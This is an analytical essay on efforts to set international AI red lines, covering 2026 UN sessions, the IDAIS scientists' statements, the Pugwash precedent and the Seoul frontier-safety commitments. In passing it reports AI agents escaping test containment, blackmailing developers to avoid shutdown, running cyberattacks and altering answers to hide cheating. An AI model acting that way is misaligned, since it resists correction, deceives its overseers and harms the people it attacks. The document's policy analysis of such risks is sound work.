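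The Geneva meeting does not seem to have produced the list either. Two months later, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks was "already in our hands". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was less satisfied. In November he told the Security Council that states should use the panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation, which meant agreeing on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His request suggests that Geneva had not supplied those baselines.

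Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had been blunter when he addressed the Human Rights Council on 7 September, asking of AI governance, "where is the action?" He appealed for red lines to the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains, a much smaller group than the UN's full membership. He also wanted independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). As Stanciuc reported, he described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, as "too powerful". By that standard, OpenAI's agents were already too powerful in July, before any government had set such a red line.

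A group of governments came closer to acting on 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the Global Call's launch, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a call for control of frontier AI models. AI Safety Connect's later count was higher, so others may have joined. The signatories wanted shared reports of serious incidents and mandatory testing before release, with outside experts given enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), this body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

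This proposal is the closest text to the Global Call that governments have signed, but it does not set red lines. If a model crossed one of its thresholds, states would meet, but the proposal would not oblige them to stop anyone. The thresholds, which the signatories have not set, therefore work more like early warnings. Germany, Canada and Singapore signed, while the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

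### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

The next day the Security Council discussed the same dangers in its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Its first formal meeting on AI had been in July 2023, under a British presidency, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France, which held the presidency this time, invited Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, and the heads of three AI companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

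Bengio told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". He said that AI agents had escaped containment that summer, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. One of the attacks, on Hugging Face, had involved about 17,600 actions over five days, by the company's count. Bengio also rejected the companies' usual excuse for not slowing down, that their rivals would overtake them. "The race is not a law of nature", he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He called on governments to license frontier AI, which is also part of the Global Call's enforcement plan.

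Altman partly conceded Bengio's point. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, but he did not say how far behind its competitors it would be willing to fall. He also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

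Amodei offered the most specific plan. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system for dangerous incidents. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he also wanted common standards for testing models and for dealing with misuse and loss of control.

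The first step would be easy mainly because governments would give up so little. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to make biological weapons, with AI or without it, so a new ban would matter mostly for the duties it placed on AI developers. Verification would be much harder. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining the Convention, which had no inspectors to stop it, and an AI model is easier to copy and hide than a weapons factory. The alert system might not need to wait for the other two steps, because either side could warn the other about an accident without giving up a capability. That same week, the US Treasury Secretary said his government had proposed a notification channel to China.

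Bengio acknowledged in the chamber that many people suspect company heads who talk about catastrophe of advertising their products. Roytburg worries that only a few rich companies could easily meet the demanding safety rules that Amodei and Altman want. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, was more concerned about concentrated power than about powerful AI. He told the Council that his staff had tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they had to use an open Chinese model.

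China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, promoted open-source models, and warned against countries "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that he also called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security. Pakistan's foreign minister said that the top priority was to "retain human judgment and control" over AI, but that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, so the similarity between the two statements is unsurprising.

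Neither objection applies to every red line. No country needs AI-designed pathogens to develop, so a ban on them could pass both Fu's test and Pakistan's, but a licensing system might not. If American and European officials decided which models were safe enough to sell, Chinese developers could be shut out of foreign markets, and Pakistan might lose access to cheap open models.

The Security Council was in no position to settle this, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution and two of them had rejected global rules outright or come close to it. The American representative said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". That is hard to reconcile with the Global Call organisers' listing of Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails. Russia's deputy ambassador said that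 states should decide on controls at the national level. France wanted common rules within the UN, and Britain wanted a single set of global standards. The session was a briefing and ended without a decision on red lines.

### The 2026 deadline

By then, AI had become one of the main subjects at the UN. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches at September's General Debate mentioned it, up from five speeches four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 135 leaders. A leader who mentions AI may be asking for more computing power, which many poorer countries want, rather than for limits.

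On 23 November, Guterres and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In its Call to Action, the summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that a Finnish minister saw this as a response to September's call by the 21 countries, led by Finland and Norway.

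In Bridgetown, Guterres asked states to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within the next year, or by November 2027, almost a year after the Global Call's deadline. He asked for risk management rather than red lines, so states could adopt his framework without prohibiting anything. Even so, The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) said international regulation appeared "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China competed for the lead.

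By early December 2026 no UN body had adopted a red-lines text, and no government appears to have tabled one. Governments cannot meet the letter's deadline, because fewer than four weeks remain to agree on prohibitions, write them into law and set up inspectors. The organisers' easier target is still possible in theory, because a few willing countries could quickly announce treaty talks. The leaders who signed September's call would be the obvious candidates to do so, but they asked states only to "consider" a new body.

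Lethal autonomous weapons, one of the organisers' ten examples, have a longer history at the UN, which suggests that such agreements are slow to reach. In 2023, Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty on these weapons by 2026. On 24 November 2026, he was still urging states to start negotiating.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), and in late November the UN had yet to choose his successor. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues consider the choice critical for AI governance (*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). Rotenberg signed the Global Call, and he may be right that a committed Secretary-General could keep the subject on the UN's agenda, though no Secretary-General can make the Security Council's permanent members agree. The next attempt at an agreement may come from outside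 the UN. Britain will lead the G20, which includes the United States and China, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI.

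## Whom do the signatories speak for?

The signatories of the IDAIS statements came by invitation, not as delegates of a university or a scientific society. IDAIS publishes their names for its first four meetings. The table sorts them by employer, not nationality, so a Chinese-born professor at Berkeley counts as Western.

| Statement | Chinese institutions | Western | Singaporean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
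| Oxford, 2023 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 19 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 24 |
| Venice, 2024 | 11 | 18 | 2 | 31 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 32 |

These 106 signatures come from only 58 people: 25 from Chinese institutions, 31 from Western ones and 2 from Singapore. Six people signed all four statements: Bengio; Russell; Yao; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University; Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI; and Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum. Zhang Ya-Qin may be a seventh, because only one of two published lists of the Venice signatories includes him. All four founders signed again in London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

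Some of the Western signatories were organisers. At Venice, four of the 18 worked for the Safe AI Forum itself. The lists also cover the AI industry unevenly. People from ByteDance, Zhipu AI and StepFun signed at least once, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent did. Among the big American developers, only Anthropic had an employee on the lists, though Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advised xAI.

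The Global Call attracted many more Western supporters but few new Chinese ones. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website features 65 individuals, four of them from mainland China (Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi). All four had already signed an IDAIS statement, compared with only nine of the other 61. At least four mainland organisations also signed, but one co-hosted the Beijing meeting, Zeng runs another, and a third is Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), whose chief executive had signed in Beijing.

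Many of the Call's supporters are not AI scientists. The longer list, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, includes a bank's head of cybersecurity research and a financial expert at the International Monetary Fund. They can reasonably call on governments to act, but their signatures are not evidence of what AI systems can do.

### Ties to governments

Both the Chinese and the Western signatories include people with official ties. Some of the Chinese ties are close, and several Western signatories have held public office or work for official bodies.

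| Signatory | Ties to governments or official bodies |
|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua, a state university; met a Politburo member in July 2025 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founded an institute at Tsinghua; foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua; has chaired the expert committee that advises the science ministry on AI governance |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; served on the UN's advisory body on AI |
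| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain |
| Wei Kai and Hu Naying | Work at CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which the British government publishes; co-chairs the UN's scientific panel |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Met the same Politburo member as Yao, and a Chinese vice minister |
| Ed Felten | Former deputy chief technology officer at the White House; part-time member of a federal privacy board when he signed |
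| Sana Khareghani | Former head of the British government's Office for AI |
| Karine Perset | Led AI work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, when she signed |
| Mary Robinson | Former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief |

A post at a state university or membership of a national academy is weak evidence that a signatory speaks for a government. Russell doesn't speak for the state of California just because he teaches at the University of California. Nobody thinks Zhang HongJiang, who founded the Beijing Academy of AI, speaks for the US government, though he is a foreign member of the American academy of engineering.

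Advisory and civil-service roles are more informative. Concordia AI describes CAICT as important in safety testing, policy advice and standard-setting, and CAICT promotes the safety pledges that Chinese companies have made. Two of its staff signed in Shanghai, so the text had at least reached people who help to write Chinese rules. Felten is probably the closest American counterpart. When he signed at Oxford, he had a part-time seat on the federal board that oversees privacy in counter-terrorism programmes, but that board does not make AI policy, and he had left the White House years before.

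The Communist Party supervises Chinese universities, and a professor who publicly contradicts settled policy takes a greater risk than a colleague in Montreal or Berkeley would. So when Xue or Yao signs the same kind of statement several times and keeps his post, the government probably tolerates the position, though it may not have adopted it. Tolerating it is also easy while nobody is asking the government to do anything. Bengio's signature doesn't show what the American or Canadian government would accept, because he can sign whatever he likes.

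### Do other AI researchers agree?

The best-known evidence on researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, and 2,778 took part. Half of them saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

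Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among those who declined to answer the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the one in seven who answered would be more worried than the field as a whole. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result on the grounds that the survey used four questions about outcomes of this kind and got similar answers, with a median of 5 percent on most and 10 percent on one. This is a fair answer to the complaint about wording, but it doesn't address who chose to reply.

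A team at University College London reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team questioned more than 4,000 researchers, whose answers suggest they are not concerned about that threat. The two surveys may conflict less than they seem to. A 5 percent chance of extinction is enormous if taken literally, since few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. But someone who writes "5 percent" on a questionnaire may mean only that she can't rule extinction out, and may worry much more about disinformation or her own job.

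Estimates of extinction risk are a poor guide to whether researchers support red lines. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely could still want to ban AI that designs pathogens, and someone who puts the risk at 20 percent could think a treaty hopeless.

There is even less evidence from China. AI Impacts probably reached some researchers there, since many Chinese authors publish at the main conferences, but no published survey seems to focus on them. The closest substitute is *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024), a poll of 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do society more good than harm. Another version, on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that misaligned AI came last among the likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Among the problems AI might cause,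 the students worried most about surveillance, which the Beijing red lines do not cover.

The same students were much closer to the signatories on cooperation. About 61 percent thought AI would not be safe unless China and the United States worked together, while 26 percent thought it would be safe regardless. So it seems possible to want cooperation without sharing the signatories' fears.

Yann LeCun is the most prominent Western sceptic. Chinese scientists who reject the framing are less well known abroad, perhaps because there are fewer of them or because they have little reason to argue about it in English. Some Chinese scientists outside the IDAIS circle share its worries. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is on none of the four lists, but he briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, according to Concordia AI, he warned that systems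 in charge of their own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

The signatories represent a senior and unusually worried part of the field. Other researchers share their fears, but the signatories cannot claim that most share their priorities, and nobody has measured how many researchers in China do.

### The Pugwash precedent

Even if the signatories don't represent their field, they might change governments' minds. This is the hope behind the comparison with the Pugwash conferences, the first of which brought 22 scientists together in Nova Scotia in July 1957. Some Pugwash participants had helped build nuclear weapons, and many could get a private hearing from their own governments.

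Nuclear testing is one of the better documented cases of their influence. In the early 1960s, Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to check whether suspicious tremors were secret underground tests, but Moscow regarded them as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, which would need fewer foreign visitors. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal.

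The scientists had given the two leaders something to negotiate about, but it is hard to say how much that mattered. The Cuban missile crisis took place between the London meeting and Khrushchev's letter, and the public was already angry about radioactive fallout. Either might have produced a treaty without Pugwash.

Historians also credit scientific contacts with changing Soviet views on missile defence. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, dismissed the American case for limiting such defences, but his government signed a treaty to limit them five years later. Soviet scientists had heard the case from American colleagues at Pugwash and elsewhere. But the cost of the defences and the American lead in technology were also good reasons to sign. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that scientists found it hard to reach Soviet leaders but could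 have a large effect if they did, because no legislature or lobby stood in the way. If China is similar, the IDAIS organisers were sensible to seek meetings with senior officials there. Access is easier in Washington, but more people there can block what scientists propose.

Even the successes were limited. Governments had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, roughly ten times as many as when Pugwash began. In July 2026, Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican concluded that "we failed" to take humanity's chance to avoid living in permanent fear of these weapons (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026).

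AI scientists also have a harder job than their predecessors. Governments owned the bombs, so a scientist who persuaded a president or a general secretary had persuaded someone who controlled them. Most frontier models belong to private companies, whose customers and investors want better ones. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb did, but researchers still disagree about whether the worst AI disasters are possible. A seismometer can detect a large explosion from another continent, but no instrument can detect that a model has been copied.

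### Have the scientists changed government policy?

One reason to think the scientists have influence is their access to officials. Officials met them in Beijing in 2024 and again in Shanghai in 2025, when Hinton and Yao also saw Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Premier Li Qiang said at a conference that week that humans should always control AI, but the timing alone doesn't show that the scientists had persuaded him.

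However, Chinese officials were using such language before IDAIS existed, so the scientists may have reinforced the idea but can't have introduced it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements of this kind. In one, from July 2023, China's UN ambassador at the time, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The first IDAIS meeting took place three months later. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, which also calls for human control, came out about two weeks before that meeting.

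More distinctive wording would be better evidence of influence. If a government banned AI that copies itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", the Beijing statement would be the obvious source, whereas general remarks about safety and control could have come from many sources. Concordia AI notes that the official readouts of Hinton's meetings do not reveal which risks he and the officials discussed, so outsiders cannot trace what the officials took from him. The American and Chinese presidents have agreed on only one limit, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and it is not among the five Beijing lines.

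Incidents explain some of the later changes better. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, American and Chinese officials discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Finland and Norway led that week's call for control of frontier models. No Finnish or Norwegian institution appears on the four IDAIS lists, so those governments evidently became alarmed without an IDAIS meeting.

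But the scientists had worked on an alert system long before governments showed much interest. In 2024, the Venice signatories asked for incident reporting and a global contingency plan. In July 2025, experts held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Its hosts included Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford's AI governance programme and two Tsinghua centres, and each of the five had a leader or founder who had signed an IDAIS statement. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao, who works at one of those Tsinghua centres, suggested that the US and China name the responsible departments, agree on which incidents require notification, and hold regular talks between officials and technical experts.

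Most likely, as with the seismic stations, scientists had a plan ready and a frightening summer gave governments a reason to want one. This is a guess, because neither government seems to have credited the scientists publicly, and officials who handle nuclear or cyber crises could have thought of a hotline themselves.

Scientists also have little control over whether governments trust each other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that Washington and Beijing each see the other as the problem. Even companies in the same country find it hard to let a rival check their work. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, which were already on sale to the public.

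## What did companies and governments promise at Seoul?

Companies and governments have made their own promises about frontier AI, starting with the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed on it with the EU at the AI Safety Summit in the UK. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anybody intends it. It identifies cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and also mentions disinformation and "issues of control".

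The governments agreed on what could go wrong with AI, but they did not set any limits or agree on how much risk would be too much. They resolved to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which they accepted might differ from country to country. Neither Beijing nor Washington had to change any rules to sign.

Six months later, a second summit in Seoul produced two texts on that question. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, each promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk from its own models. The next day, 27 governments and the EU signed the Seoul ministerial statement, in which they planned to work on shared thresholds. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the governments had agreed to "set red lines", but they did not use that phrase, and it implies a stronger promise than they made.

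### The companies' promise

The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. These documents explain how the companies will deal with severe risks. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The duties that concern thresholds come in five steps.

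1. The company assesses the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples of intolerable situations.
3. It checks whether a model has reached a threshold, and monitors how close the model is.
4. It describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting it from thieves.
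5. It continues to develop or release the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company decides it could not accept a model that enables a biology student to make a known pathogen. Its tests show that a new model can do this, so it adds filters that block dangerous questions and hires testers to try to get round them. The company may release the model if the testers fail, but if they succeed and nobody can repair the filters, it has to keep the model back and perhaps stop developing it. A model released this way still has the dangerous knowledge behind its filters, so it would probably violate the Beijing scientists' red line on weapons.

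The company makes almost every judgement in this process. It should take advice on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", its home government, meaning that of the country where it has its headquarters. Zhipu AI would consult Beijing and OpenAI would consult Washington, and nobody would have to compare the results. The thresholds should also be consistent with any relevant international agreements that the home government has joined. This rule could have been important if governments had later agreed on thresholds of their own.

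Outsiders have a smaller role. The companies accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but they did not appoint anyone to do so. They promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves none of them could comply by saying so. They may also withhold information that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, if they think the harm would be disproportionate to the public benefit.

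Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Two more Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened: MiniMax, which makes chatbots and multimedia models, and 01.ai, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the American companies Nvidia and Magic joined on the same day. This brought the total to twenty, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have not signed.

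### The governments' promise

Governments promised much less than companies did. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers said that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, so even complete success would have produced only proposals. The British government's press release made this sound firmer, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds.

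The ministers also chose the word "severe", while the companies had written "intolerable". A developer could use a threshold for severe risk to decide when it needs safeguards, but not when to stop because those safeguards are inadequate. It would probably work as an early-warning threshold, and each company would still decide where to stop.

The ministers named two dangers that could be severe. One was a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The other was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission".

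The ministers' wording on replication is very close to the Beijing red line from two months earlier, but looser, because it does not require human assistance. The ministers may have borrowed the phrase, but it is also an obvious way to describe the problem. At one of their sessions, Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, mentioned the Beijing red lines and asked governments to go further. He wanted an international network to test for early warning signs in every country that develops frontier AI, and common procedures for responding when a model crosses a threshold. These might include compulsory human oversight until the developer had proved the model safe. The ministers agreed to cooperate on testing but did not agree on response procedures.

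The ministers' list does not mention AI help with nuclear weapons. It also does not name cyberattacks as a severe risk, although the same governments had worried about cybersecurity at Bletchley. By writing "non-state actors", the ministers also excluded their own weapons laboratories.

### China's absence

China did not sign the ministerial statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists as signatories 25 of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley, plus Mexico and New Zealand. The three missing countries are China, Brazil and Ireland, though Ireland is partly covered by the EU's signature. China also did not sign the Seoul Declaration, a more general text that ten countries and the EU had signed the day before.

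The British government gave no reason for this. It said only that Chinese officials, academics and companies had attended in person, that China had "engaged in" the discussions on safety, and that it looked forward to further work with China. The dangers listed in the statement were probably not the obstacle, because China belongs to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and had accepted at Bletchley that control of AI was a concern. China may have objected to the reference to human rights law, or to developing thresholds in a group that Western governments led, but this is guesswork.

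### Paris and New Delhi

Both promises were due at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The French hosts had widened the agenda to include jobs, energy and public access to AI, and the closing statement contained no risk thresholds. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China signed the statement. The United States and Britain did not. Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security.

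At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than eighty countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that dealt with safety in general terms. The organisers of the Global Call had hoped that participants would endorse red lines there, but they did not.

| Text | United States | China | What it contains on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Nothing |
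| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | A plan to propose some by February 2025 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing |

At these summits, the two governments signed the same text only when it did not mention thresholds. Officials may have privately continued the work begun at Seoul, but there is little sign that they finished it. Germany, Canada and Singapore signed both the Seoul statement and the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. They would probably not have asked for agreed thresholds in the 2026 call if the Seoul process had already produced them.

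### Which companies published their thresholds?

The companies did better than the governments. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had proposed documents of this kind in 2023. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and nine set conditions for halting a release. A framework can keep the promise without a capability threshold, because the Seoul commitments also allow companies to define thresholds by estimates of risk or by the safeguards in place.

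None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found. Five of the other seventeen had not published one either: IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Some signatories outside China therefore missed the deadline too, though most met it.

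The most recent review is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that asked seven experts to grade nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then Z.ai and Mistral were both sixteen months late and still had no published framework. The institute did not grade MiniMax or 01.ai.

Z.ai does seem to have some kind of threshold. In late 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that it had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company in that case. But a threshold that only the company and perhaps a regulator can see does not satisfy the Seoul commitments, and people abroad cannot compare it with other companies' thresholds.

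Z.ai may have little reason to publish. Regulators already require Chinese developers to remove illegal content and report it, and if a company announces its own definition of intolerable risk, the government might prefer a different one. The institute's reviewers criticized leaving the whole matter to the government as "complete passivity", though they also thought Z.ai was more open than other Chinese companies.

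A Chinese developer that wanted a framework could start from the one that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. The laboratory is a state-backed institute and is not among the Seoul signatories. Its researchers have used the framework to assess recent models, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

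Far more Chinese companies have signed a domestic pledge. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry organised the pledge, and the research academy CAICT announced it. Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the text, because some of the language is identical. In both documents, companies promise to attack their own models to find weaknesses, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and give staff responsibility for safety.

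The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge differ mainly on thresholds. Singer describes thresholds, and the steps a company takes when a model reaches one, as the heart of the Seoul commitments. The Chinese pledge has more on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and it includes a promise to take suitable precautions with open-source models, which many of the signatories publish. Singer suggests that the Chinese government found thresholds too restrictive because it wanted AI to help the economy and was anxious not to repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

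DeepSeek pledged to test its models, but apparently not to withhold one that failed. If its testers found that a new model gave a novice serious help with a nerve agent, the pledge would require the company only to have looked for the problem and to be somewhat open about the model's limits. Under the Seoul commitments, it would also have to reduce the risk or withhold the model.

The Chinese pledge may still have more effect in China than a voluntary promise would in California. Singer points out that the same alliance drew up recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the government also bases regulations on the pledge, companies could be legally required to test their models and report on them, but they would not be required to stop unless someone added a threshold.

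Singer hoped the pledge would encourage more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments in time for Paris. MiniMax and 01.ai signed ten days after his article appeared, but DeepSeek, whose success had prompted the article, did not.

### Can a company move its own threshold?

One objection to the Seoul commitments is that companies set their own thresholds and can therefore move them. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

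Several companies have used that freedom to weaken their commitments about what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced some of its binding commitments, including one on when to consider pausing development, with recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI's current framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the promises to pause in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has retreated too. Meta's 2025 framework said the company would stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk.

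Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers have serious worries about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned on the subject. Two of the seven, Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, had signed the Beijing red lines. The reviewers were not a random sample of experts, and their opinions probably affected the grades, but anyone can confirm the revisions by comparing the old and new versions of the frameworks.

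These changes are hard to reconcile with the original promise. At Seoul, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the threshold, and they made no exception for when a rival was about to release something similar. With such an exception, the threshold would achieve very little.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a published threshold at least lets outsiders judge the company, and they have a point. The reviewers noticed the retreat, and newspapers could report it, because the companies had put both the old and the new promises in writing. By contrast, Z.ai could move its threshold without anyone outside knowing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's index was already influencing discussions inside the companies, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

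But when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, it found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The biological weapons thresholds that METR collected are examples of this vagueness.

| Company | Help from a model that reaches the threshold | Who receives it |
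|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly" helps to make or obtain a weapon and use it | People with basic technical training |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful" help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Novices with a basic relevant background |
| Google DeepMind | Enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Groups with low to medium resources |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Helps to develop a biological weapon | Someone with only introductory biology |

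A model could reach one of these thresholds and not another, and a company could argue for a long time about whether its model had reached any of them. OpenAI's version has the advantage of a fixed baseline. If a company compared each new model with those already on the market, every release could look like a small step even as the total risk grew. But OpenAI still has to decide how much help is meaningful, and its leaders can overrule the advisory group that reviews the evidence. xAI went further in its 2025 framework, arguing that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks found in testing.

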